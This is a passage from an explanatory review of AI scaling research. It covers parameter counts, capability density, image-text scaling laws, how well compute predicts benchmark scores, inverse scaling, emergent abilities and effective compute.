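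Total and active parameter counts can rank models in opposite orders. Trinity Large has almost four times as many total parameters as Llama 4 Scout but fewer active ones. Qwen3.8-Max has nearly 14 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only about half as many on each token.

Even the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K2 trained on about 15.5 tokens per total parameter, below the recommended 20, but on 484 per active parameter, far above it.

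Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the rule of 6. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model with less than half as many parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 13 times as much.

### Small models that overtake large ones

Better training also lets small models match older, larger ones. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density:

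density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test score. The researchers trained six small reference models and fitted two curves, one predicting loss from model size and amount of training data, and the other predicting test score from loss. They then worked backwards through the curves to convert a model's test score into its effective parameter count. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 performs like a reference model with 12 billion parameters.

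They applied this to 29 open base models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a roughly twelvefold increase each year. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3.

The exact rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. Xiao and colleagues warn that some developers tune their models to popular tests, which inflates the scores. Xiao's team also had a stake in the result, because Tsinghua University lists the MiniCPM series among the team's models.

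The densing law's method compares each model with a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to larger and better datasets. The law is good evidence that a given parameter count soon corresponds to a different level of ability, but it doesn't show that the compute needed for the same level of ability falls twelvefold a year.

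In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, argues more broadly that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Hooker credits much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions and teaching a small model to imitate a larger one. The essay's examples of smaller models beating larger ones include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models.

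These examples are stronger evidence against parameter count than against compute. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times as much compute, because Llama-3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens. BLOOM trained on only about two tokens per parameter, so, like Gopher, it had too little training data for its size.

Hooker's pairs also compare newer small models with older large ones. Developers can use the new methods on large models too, and the best models at any given time are still large. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open models of its day, although it was not the densest. NVIDIA describes the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max as close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less, but the frontier has advanced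 by then.

Small models are slower to catch up on factual knowledge, because a model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened the way it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Among models of similar size, newer ones did not score significantly higher than older ones, although the densing law predicts a clear improvement. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted accuracy better than the active count, which makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts. Li also used accuracy on the questions to estimate the sizes of closed models. Several were plausibly larger than any open one, but each estimate could be off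 by a factor of about three in either direction.

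## Image-text models and the part played by data

Chinchilla beat Gopher mainly because it trained on more text. Research on images, video and captions shows that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Errors in these fields also fall smoothly as training compute grows, but the rate depends on the training set and the task.

### Power laws in images, video and mathematics

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of the same type as OpenAI's language models on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. A transformer can process an image as a sequence of tokens. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so the model predicts 3,072 tokens one after another. For video, a separate program compressed each frame into 256 tokens, and the model predicted 16 frames in a row.

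In each domain the loss followed the same formula:

loss = irreducible loss + (constant / compute)^exponent

The irreducible loss corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula, and the rest is the reducible loss.

| Data | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 31% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% |
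| Video | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics, including problems harder than those in training | 0.17 | 32% |

GPT-3's exponent of 0.048 does not belong in this table because it describes the whole loss, including the irreducible part, which Henighan and colleagues could not estimate for language. The three image rows can be compared because they use the same photographs at different resolutions. A tenfold increase in compute achieved less at higher resolutions.

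Two further experiments tested how well loss tracks useful ability. In the first, the team retrained its image models to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Classification errors kept falling as the models grew, even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped improving, so a model's abilities can improve even when its loss barely does. In the second, mathematics models of different sizes that had reached the same training loss did about equally well on harder problems. Larger models did better only because they reached a lower loss, so loss was a better guide than parameter count in that experiment.

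These experiments were small by current standards, with only about 100 hours of video, but smooth curves have also appeared in later work. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports one scaling pattern for both text and image losses in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI's CLIP learns to match pictures with captions instead of predicting tokens. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the model and its training set of 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that turns a caption into a list of the same length.

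In each training step, the program takes 32,768 pairs and compares every image with every caption, about a billion comparisons in all. It then adjusts both networks so that the lists for true pairs become more alike and those for false pairs less alike. The loss measures how well the model picks the right partner from the batch. Random guessing gives a loss of about 10.4 with this batch size and 9.7 with half of it, so researchers usually compare these models by test scores instead.

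A finished CLIP model can sort pictures into categories without any training on those categories, which is called zero-shot classification. To separate dogs from cats, a researcher writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", runs both phrases through the text network, and assigns each picture to the phrase whose list of numbers is most similar to the picture's. CLIP raised the best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 12% to 76%. CLIP can also be used for retrieval, which means finding the picture that belongs to a caption. Retrieval is often scored by the share of captions for which the right picture is among the model's top five.

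### Two training sets with different slopes

OpenAI kept its 400 million pairs private, so outsiders could not study how CLIP improves with scale. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, did so with public data from LAION, an open research group. They trained 29 models and varied three things:

- model size, from 150 million to 1.37 billion parameters
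- the training set, with 80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion pairs
- the length of training, with 3, 13 or 34 billion pairs processed, counting repeats

The largest run used roughly 4 × 10²² FLOP, about 290 times as much compute as the smallest run and an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The resulting model reached 78% accuracy on ImageNet.

Parameter count was a poor guide even within this family. The two smallest designs both have about 150 million parameters, but one cuts each picture into 49 patches and the other into 196. The finer patches take 2.8 times the compute per image-text pair. With the longest training on the largest dataset, the finer patches raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.5% to 70.2%.

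Cherti and colleagues then fitted power laws to the errors of their own models and OpenAI's. The table shows the fraction of the error that a tenfold increase in compute removes.

| Test | Exponent, OpenAI's data | Exponent, LAION | Fall in error, OpenAI's data | Fall in error, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 0.16 | 0.11 | 31% | 22% |
| Harder variants of ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.13 | 42% | 26% |
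| MS-COCO retrieval | 0.05 | 0.08 | 11% | 17% |
| Flickr30K retrieval | 0.10 | 0.19 | 21% | 35% |

OpenAI's data gave faster progress in classification, and LAION's gave faster progress in retrieval. The same reversal shows up when a single design, with 428 million parameters, trains on each dataset:

| Training set | Pairs processed | ImageNet accuracy | MS-COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 13 billion | 75.5% | 61.1% |
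| LAION, 400 million pairs | 13 billion | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| LAION, 2.3 billion pairs | 34 billion | 75.2% | 71.1% |

The models in the first two rows have the same parameter count, amount of data and training compute, yet each clearly outperforms the other on one test. On ImageNet, a model trained on LAION's data needed 2.6 times the compute to come close to OpenAI's result. Results also varied within classification. Of the models in the first two rows, LAION's recognised 90% of car models, against 78% for OpenAI's, but it read only 50% of house-number digits, against 58%.

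Compute therefore does not translate into ability at a fixed rate, and the discrepancy grows with scale. If two models start with the same ImageNet error, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut that error by about 52% on OpenAI's slope and 40% on LAION's.

Too little data can also waste compute. The 428-million-parameter design scored 64.8% on ImageNet after processing 34 billion pairs from the smallest LAION set, about 425 passes through the data. With the largest set, it scored 68.9% after 3 billion pairs, using less than a tenth of the compute.

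Cherti and colleagues hypothesized that the difference in data was the cause. LAION used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to select pairs whose image and caption matched well, which may favour retrieval, while OpenAI's selection may have been closer to ImageNet. They ruled out batch size as the main cause because changing it moved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the main comparison included only three OpenAI models, and nobody outside OpenAI could train more models on its private data.

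Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) provided a better test in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. They trained the same model designs on three public datasets of 1.4 billion image-text pairs each. Models improved faster in classification on DataComp than on an updated LAION dataset, but about equally fast in retrieval. The third dataset, DFN, gave better results on both tasks. This is strong evidence that the training set itself affects how well models perform for a given amount of compute.

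The training method matters too. Nezhurina and colleagues compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. CLIP did better with small compute budgets, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, so a choice based on a small trial would have been wrong for larger budgets. The fitted curve also overestimated how well a large MaMMUT model would do on ImageNet, predicting 82.0% (with a range of 81.5% to 82.6%) when the model scored 80.3%. Repeated data may explain the shortfall, because the model was trained on each pair about nine times and the curve came from runs with little repetition.

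*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that task and data mainly set the exponent, while a model's design mainly shifts the starting point. The MaMMUT result is a partial exception, since changing the method altered the exponent on the same data.

Language models show the same dependence on data. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), a single data exponent explained only 17% of the variation in loss on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Models whose training data lacked code or mathematics improved more slowly as the number of training tokens grew.

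### Rare concepts and missing captions

A large dataset can still contain very few examples of a particular thing. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how this affects model performance for 4,029 concepts, such as objects, scenes and activities. They counted the image-caption pairs in five training sets where both the picture and the caption contained each concept, then compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

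For the CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 takes 900 more. The next gain of that size takes 9,000 more, and the one after that 90,000.

The team tested whether models recognise common concepts better only because those concepts have more training pictures that resemble the test pictures. They examined a model trained without the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests. Its accuracy was lower but still rose with concept frequency. The same was true of models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts. The experiments did not vary the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else fixed, so some of the effect could still come from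 rare things being harder to recognise.

Collecting more web data does not fix the imbalance by itself. In every training set, more than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare, and the rare concepts were largely the same across sets. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. But model size did help. Among the more capable models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed.

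Some information hardly appears in captions at all, because people rarely write down what anyone can see. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested 32 models from the family that Cherti and colleagues had trained. Errors on ImageNet fall steeply with compute, but results on four kinds of reasoning were much worse:

| Ability | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|
| Spatial relations | No improvement |
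| Order of events in time | No improvement |
| Counting | Some improvement, but human level would take several orders of magnitude more compute |
| Negation, such as "no dog" | Very slight improvement, with errors still around 87% |

These results apply to CLIP-type models trained on web captions. They do not show that larger models of other kinds, or models trained on more detailed captions, would fail in the same way.

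### Training on several kinds of data together

Many newer models learn from text, images and sometimes sound. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including speech, code and molecules written as strings of symbols, and fits the Chinchilla formula to each kind separately. With ten times the parameters, the part of the loss due to limited model size fell by 57% for code and molecules, 34% for text and 26% for images. These rates also depend on the set-up, since the model-size exponent for text was 0.18, about half the one in the Chinchilla paper.

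Next they trained single models on pairs of data types and added an interaction to the formula:

combined loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the total number of tokens. C is the maximum benefit the two types can give each other. The last two terms represent competition for the model's limited capacity and training. If they add up to more than C, the combined model does worse than two separate models, and if they add up to less, it does better, which the paper calls synergy.

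For speech and text, the formula predicted that synergy would begin at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, did show synergy. The prediction held well beyond the 6.7-billion-parameter models used for the fit, although the team tested only one pair of data types at the larger size. The result also means that adding a second kind of data can hurt a small model and help a large one.

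*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) extends this approach to text, images and audio. Its formula allows text to affect images differently from how images affect text, and it accounts for uneven mixtures and repeated data.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, found a closer match with language models. Native models learn from text and images from the start, whereas most vision-language models join a pretrained language model to a separately trained image network. Across 457 models, the average loss fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.049, almost the same as GPT-3's 0.048. Feeding image patches straight into the main network gave nearly the same exponent as using a separate image network. The fitted formula also predicted the loss of larger, 8-billion-parameter models with an average error of about 0.6%.

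That average covers three kinds of data, with exponents of 0.042 for text, 0.046 for documents that mix text and pictures, and 0.061 for captions. Changing the training mixture moved the average exponent only between 0.046 and 0.049, a much smaller effect than Cherti and colleagues saw. But these models take in images and produce only text. Their loss therefore still measures text prediction, so a resemblance to language models is less surprising.

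*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) studied models that also generate images. For language, the best balance between parameters and data was close to Chinchilla's. Image generation needed data to grow faster, so no single balance was best for both. Even so, the combined model matched a text-only model on language and did at least as well as an image-only model on images.

Total compute is also hard to interpret when a model is trained on several kinds of data. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) fits a separate curve for text loss, which shows how much compute a multimodal model needs to match a given text-only result. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) examines language models that start training on images partway through. Earlier text training carried over well to documents that mix text and pictures, but contributed almost nothing to predicting captions.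 Two such models with the same total compute could therefore have very different losses on captions, depending on when training on images began.

*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) predicts the loss of vision-language models built on language models from different families, without using size as an input. Parameter counts are unreliable across families and token counts are often secret, so the formula instead uses a score for the language model's text ability before it was trained on images.

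## How well training compute predicts test scores

Scaling laws predict loss, but people judge a model by the tasks it can do. Benchmark scores tend to rise with training compute, but on some tasks they show no relationship to compute or fall as it increases.

### Benchmark accuracy against compute

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models struggled to beat guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse than guessing because they misunderstood the question format. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 it rose by about 17 points, but the scores were much more scattered around the trend.

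These slopes do not isolate the effect of compute, because methods also improved over the period. DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older models trained with the same amount of compute. The trends also leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. That could bias the result, since reasoning models such as o1 often score higher than expected from their training compute.

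METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at least half the time. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared METR's results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found that models trained with ten times the compute could handle tasks about five times as long. The fitted line accounted for 73% of the variation between models (R² = 0.73). Release date predicted task length better than compute did, probably because later models also use better methods. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could handle much longer tasks.

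With only GPT models included, the fit was much closer and the gain smaller, with task length multiplying by 3.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. But that fit is based on only four models. One reader of the analysis also pointed out that METR mainly tests frontier models, and that compute would probably predict task length better across models of all sizes.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

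A single benchmark can compare only the models that took it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models that took different benchmarks by using item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes the theory as a family of statistical models that link a trait that can't be observed directly to responses that can.

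Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model an ability, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Together they give the score to expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

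| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model with an ability score of 150 is 4.6 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty. Multiplying that gap by ARC-AGI's slope gives 0.97, which the formula converts to a predicted score of 72%. ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range of ability.

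Epoch AI's program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. This works because the tests have models in common. Suppose model A gets 50% on a hard test, model B gets 80% on an easy one, and model C gets 30% on the hard test and 85% on the easy one. C did worse than A and better than B, so A probably ranks above B even though they share no test.

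The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. To enter the index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible scores as well as a best estimate.

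The calculation uses no information about compute or release dates, so any link between the index and compute comes from the test results. It assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Epoch AI tested that assumption on an earlier version of the index, with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while several of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Two models with the same index score can therefore have quite different strengths.

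Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to popular benchmarks, which would inflate their index scores. Lewis compares the index to an IQ scale because the size of each interval depends on statistical assumptions.

Comparisons of the index with training compute lack the same data as Denain's comparison. According to replies to readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and Epoch AI tests small models less often. Epoch AI also used the index to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year, so a single line relating the index to compute would soon become inaccurate.

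### Predicting scores across model families

A score cannot rise above 100%, so a rising straight line must eventually fail. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that Owen (2024) used S-shaped curves instead and combined public models from different families. A family is a set of models that one developer built in much the same way, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. Epoch AI cites Owen for the finding that scores are especially hard to forecast before the curve steepens. Every model then scores close to chance, so the scores contain little information about where the rise will begin.

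Ruan and colleagues thought combining model families in this way was a problem, because some families gain more ability than others from the same compute. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combinations of scores that best captured the differences between models. The first combination, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The next two, which mainly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

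Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ability ≈ a + b × log(compute)

The line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in each family, but a and b differed between families. Compute is therefore a good guide to which Llama 2 model is best, but a much poorer one to whether a Llama model will beat a Falcon model.

To test their forecasts, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They used a lower compute cutoff for arithmetic tasks because many of the smaller models could already do them. Predictions based on the ability measures were far more accurate than those based on compute. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The forecasts remained accurate, even for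 the much larger Llama-3.1-405B.

Using only results from weaker models, the same method predicted how GPT-4 would do on two tests of AI agents, which act over many steps. This evidence is more limited because the team checked its predictions against only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one test and only GPT-4 on the other.

These results show that test scores can predict other test scores. They are weaker evidence that compute predicts scores, because a developer has to train and test a model before using the method. Ruan and colleagues convert ability back into FLOP by estimating how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match a given model. But that figure measures ability in units of compute, and it can differ greatly from the compute the developer actually used.

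Later work accounts for the differences between model families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) builds them into its formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that models can attain with a given amount of compute, rather than the average trend. One reason for this approach is that post-training can substantially change a model's scores without changing its pretraining compute. The paper also cites evidence that training models on test-like tasks makes their scores look more predictable.

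Within a controlled set of training runs, training compute can predict benchmark accuracy very well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a simple formula that relates compute directly to accuracy, and finds that accuracy rises predictably as compute increases.

### When scores do not follow loss

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the more traditional approach, in which researchers first predict loss from compute and then predict the test score from the loss. The first step is the reliable one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the second step, using results for 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues published in 2024.

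They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as:

score ≈ a × e^(c × loss) + b

When c is 1, the transformed loss is the perplexity, and the score changes by a fixed amount for each point of perplexity. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted a line of this kind. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups:

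| Behaviour | What happens to scores as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | They get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | They change direction at least once |
| Noisy | They improve, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | They show no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | They stay low and then rise steeply, in an S-shape |

The 39% figure counts only tasks on which a straight line fits the scores closely, so it is not the share of tasks on which better models do better. Scores also rise on breakthrough tasks, and an S-shaped curve like those used by Owen and by Ruan and colleagues could describe them. Lourie and colleagues exclude these tasks because a straight line fitted to small models would miss the later rise. They give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might sort borderline tasks differently.

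The choice of text for measuring loss can also change how models compare, even when the models and their test scores stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the test of choosing the right ending, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. With loss measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better than those trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4, but worse when it was measured on code.

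Some irregular results may also come from the experiment rather than the ability being tested. The team compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study, for which it measured the loss of 200 saved models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the second study showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement methods could make such forecasts more reliable.

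*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) confirms that scores on some tasks improve steadily, while others level off and a few get worse. It trains a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on loss. Even the simpler curves were fairly accurate on average, but an average can hide large errors on a few tasks, and tasks whose scores barely change are easy to predict.

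### Inverse scaling

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and tested the entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11.

One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The bet was still a bad one, because its average result is a loss:

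0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70

The correct answer is therefore no. But the prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The examples are correct, yet they also fit the simpler, wrong rule that a bet was right if it won.

Small models did about as well as guessing. From around 10²² FLOP of training compute, accuracy fell below that level, apparently because the models had become good enough to pick up the wrong rule. It kept falling across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then scored 100%, whereas extrapolating the earlier trend would have given a score even lower than GPT-3.5's.

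Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found more reversals when they tested Google's PaLM on all 11 tasks. The largest PaLM was trained with roughly five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four.

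Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and get the answer wrong, while large models can ignore it and do the intended task. This explanation fits Hindsight Neglect well, but the team did not test it directly. On several tasks, performance did not fully recover, and the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest.

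GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, a task in which the model has to end a famous saying with an unexpected word. On another task, models had to copy a sentence containing a command without obeying it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, then declined as models became better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) measured how often inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones, occurs in ordinary benchmarks, which a contest that rewards unusual failures can't show. It found inverse scaling on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark, or 115 problems in all. On these, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. Because these failures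 affect a minority of problems, a benchmark's overall score can still rise with model size.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Breakthrough tasks raise a different difficulty, because nobody can tell from flat scores that a rise is coming. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. By that definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. GPT-3's sudden improvement in arithmetic fits this definition.

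Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps were a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its exact-match accuracy on a ten-token answer is that probability raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy on ten tokens |
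|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts exact-match accuracy from about 11% to 60%. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.70 adds only about two points, which would be easy to miss on a small test. Test scores can therefore show a long plateau and then a sudden jump even when the model improves steadily.

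The effect is weaker for short answers, such as the three-digit sums on which GPT-3's accuracy jumped from below 10% to 80% between its two largest versions. If the three digits are treated as independent, accuracy per digit must have risen from at most 46% to 93%. This rise is smaller but still large, so exact-match scoring probably explains only part of the jump. The large difference in size between the two versions may explain some of the rest.

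Ruan and colleagues offer evidence for this second explanation. A single family has only a few models, often far apart in size, so a smooth but steep curve can look like a sudden jump. The team plotted the accuracy of many models against the ability measure on four tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The scores followed smooth S-shaped curves without a change of metric. In several cases, the team could use models that did only slightly better than guessing to forecast where accuracy would rise. Forecasts based on training compute were much worse.

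Some jumps may still be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, however long it is trained. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that every jump comes from the metric, but the study uses a specially designed problem, and the number of layers is only one aspect of size. Lourie and colleagues also cite later research in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" after a change of metric.

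The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on one metric and gradual on another. The jump is real for someone who needs a correct sum, because an answer with one wrong digit is useless. The gradual metric is more useful for forecasting what a larger model will do, since it shows progress while exact-match scores are still close to zero. But it helps only with abilities that researchers have thought to test.

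## The same ability from less compute

Even where training compute predicts test scores well, the prediction soon goes out of date. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had in 2020, but it scores far higher on the MMLU exam questions. Epoch AI estimates from GPT models like these that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

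### Effective compute

Effective compute corrects for better methods by expressing a training run in terms of the methods of an earlier date:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since that date

The gain in efficiency is the number of times more compute the older methods would need to reach the same ability. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and another with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, and its methods become three times as efficient each year. The second model has 25 times the training compute, and two years of better methods multiply that by 9:

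2.5 × 10²⁵ × 9 = 2.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The gap between the two models is a factor of 225 in effective compute, compared with 25 in raw compute.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to calculate each factor's share of the growth. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and compute accounts for log 5 / log 15, or about 59%, of the growth. If efficiency instead grows sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold and compute's share drops to log 5 / log 30, or about 47%.

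Efficiency gains are much harder to measure than the growth of training compute, because a direct test would require training a model with 2012 methods and 2025 computing power, which nobody has done. Researchers instead train small models with old methods and extrapolate, or compare released models.

### Estimates from released models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 models of other designs, using data from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and the passage of time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 each year, or about 22,000 over nine to ten years.

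The formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, who led the study, has since written in an essay for Epoch AI that this is clearly false. If the developers with the biggest budgets also had the best methods, the formula can't separate the effects of budget and methods on the loss. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, argued that the error could go in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

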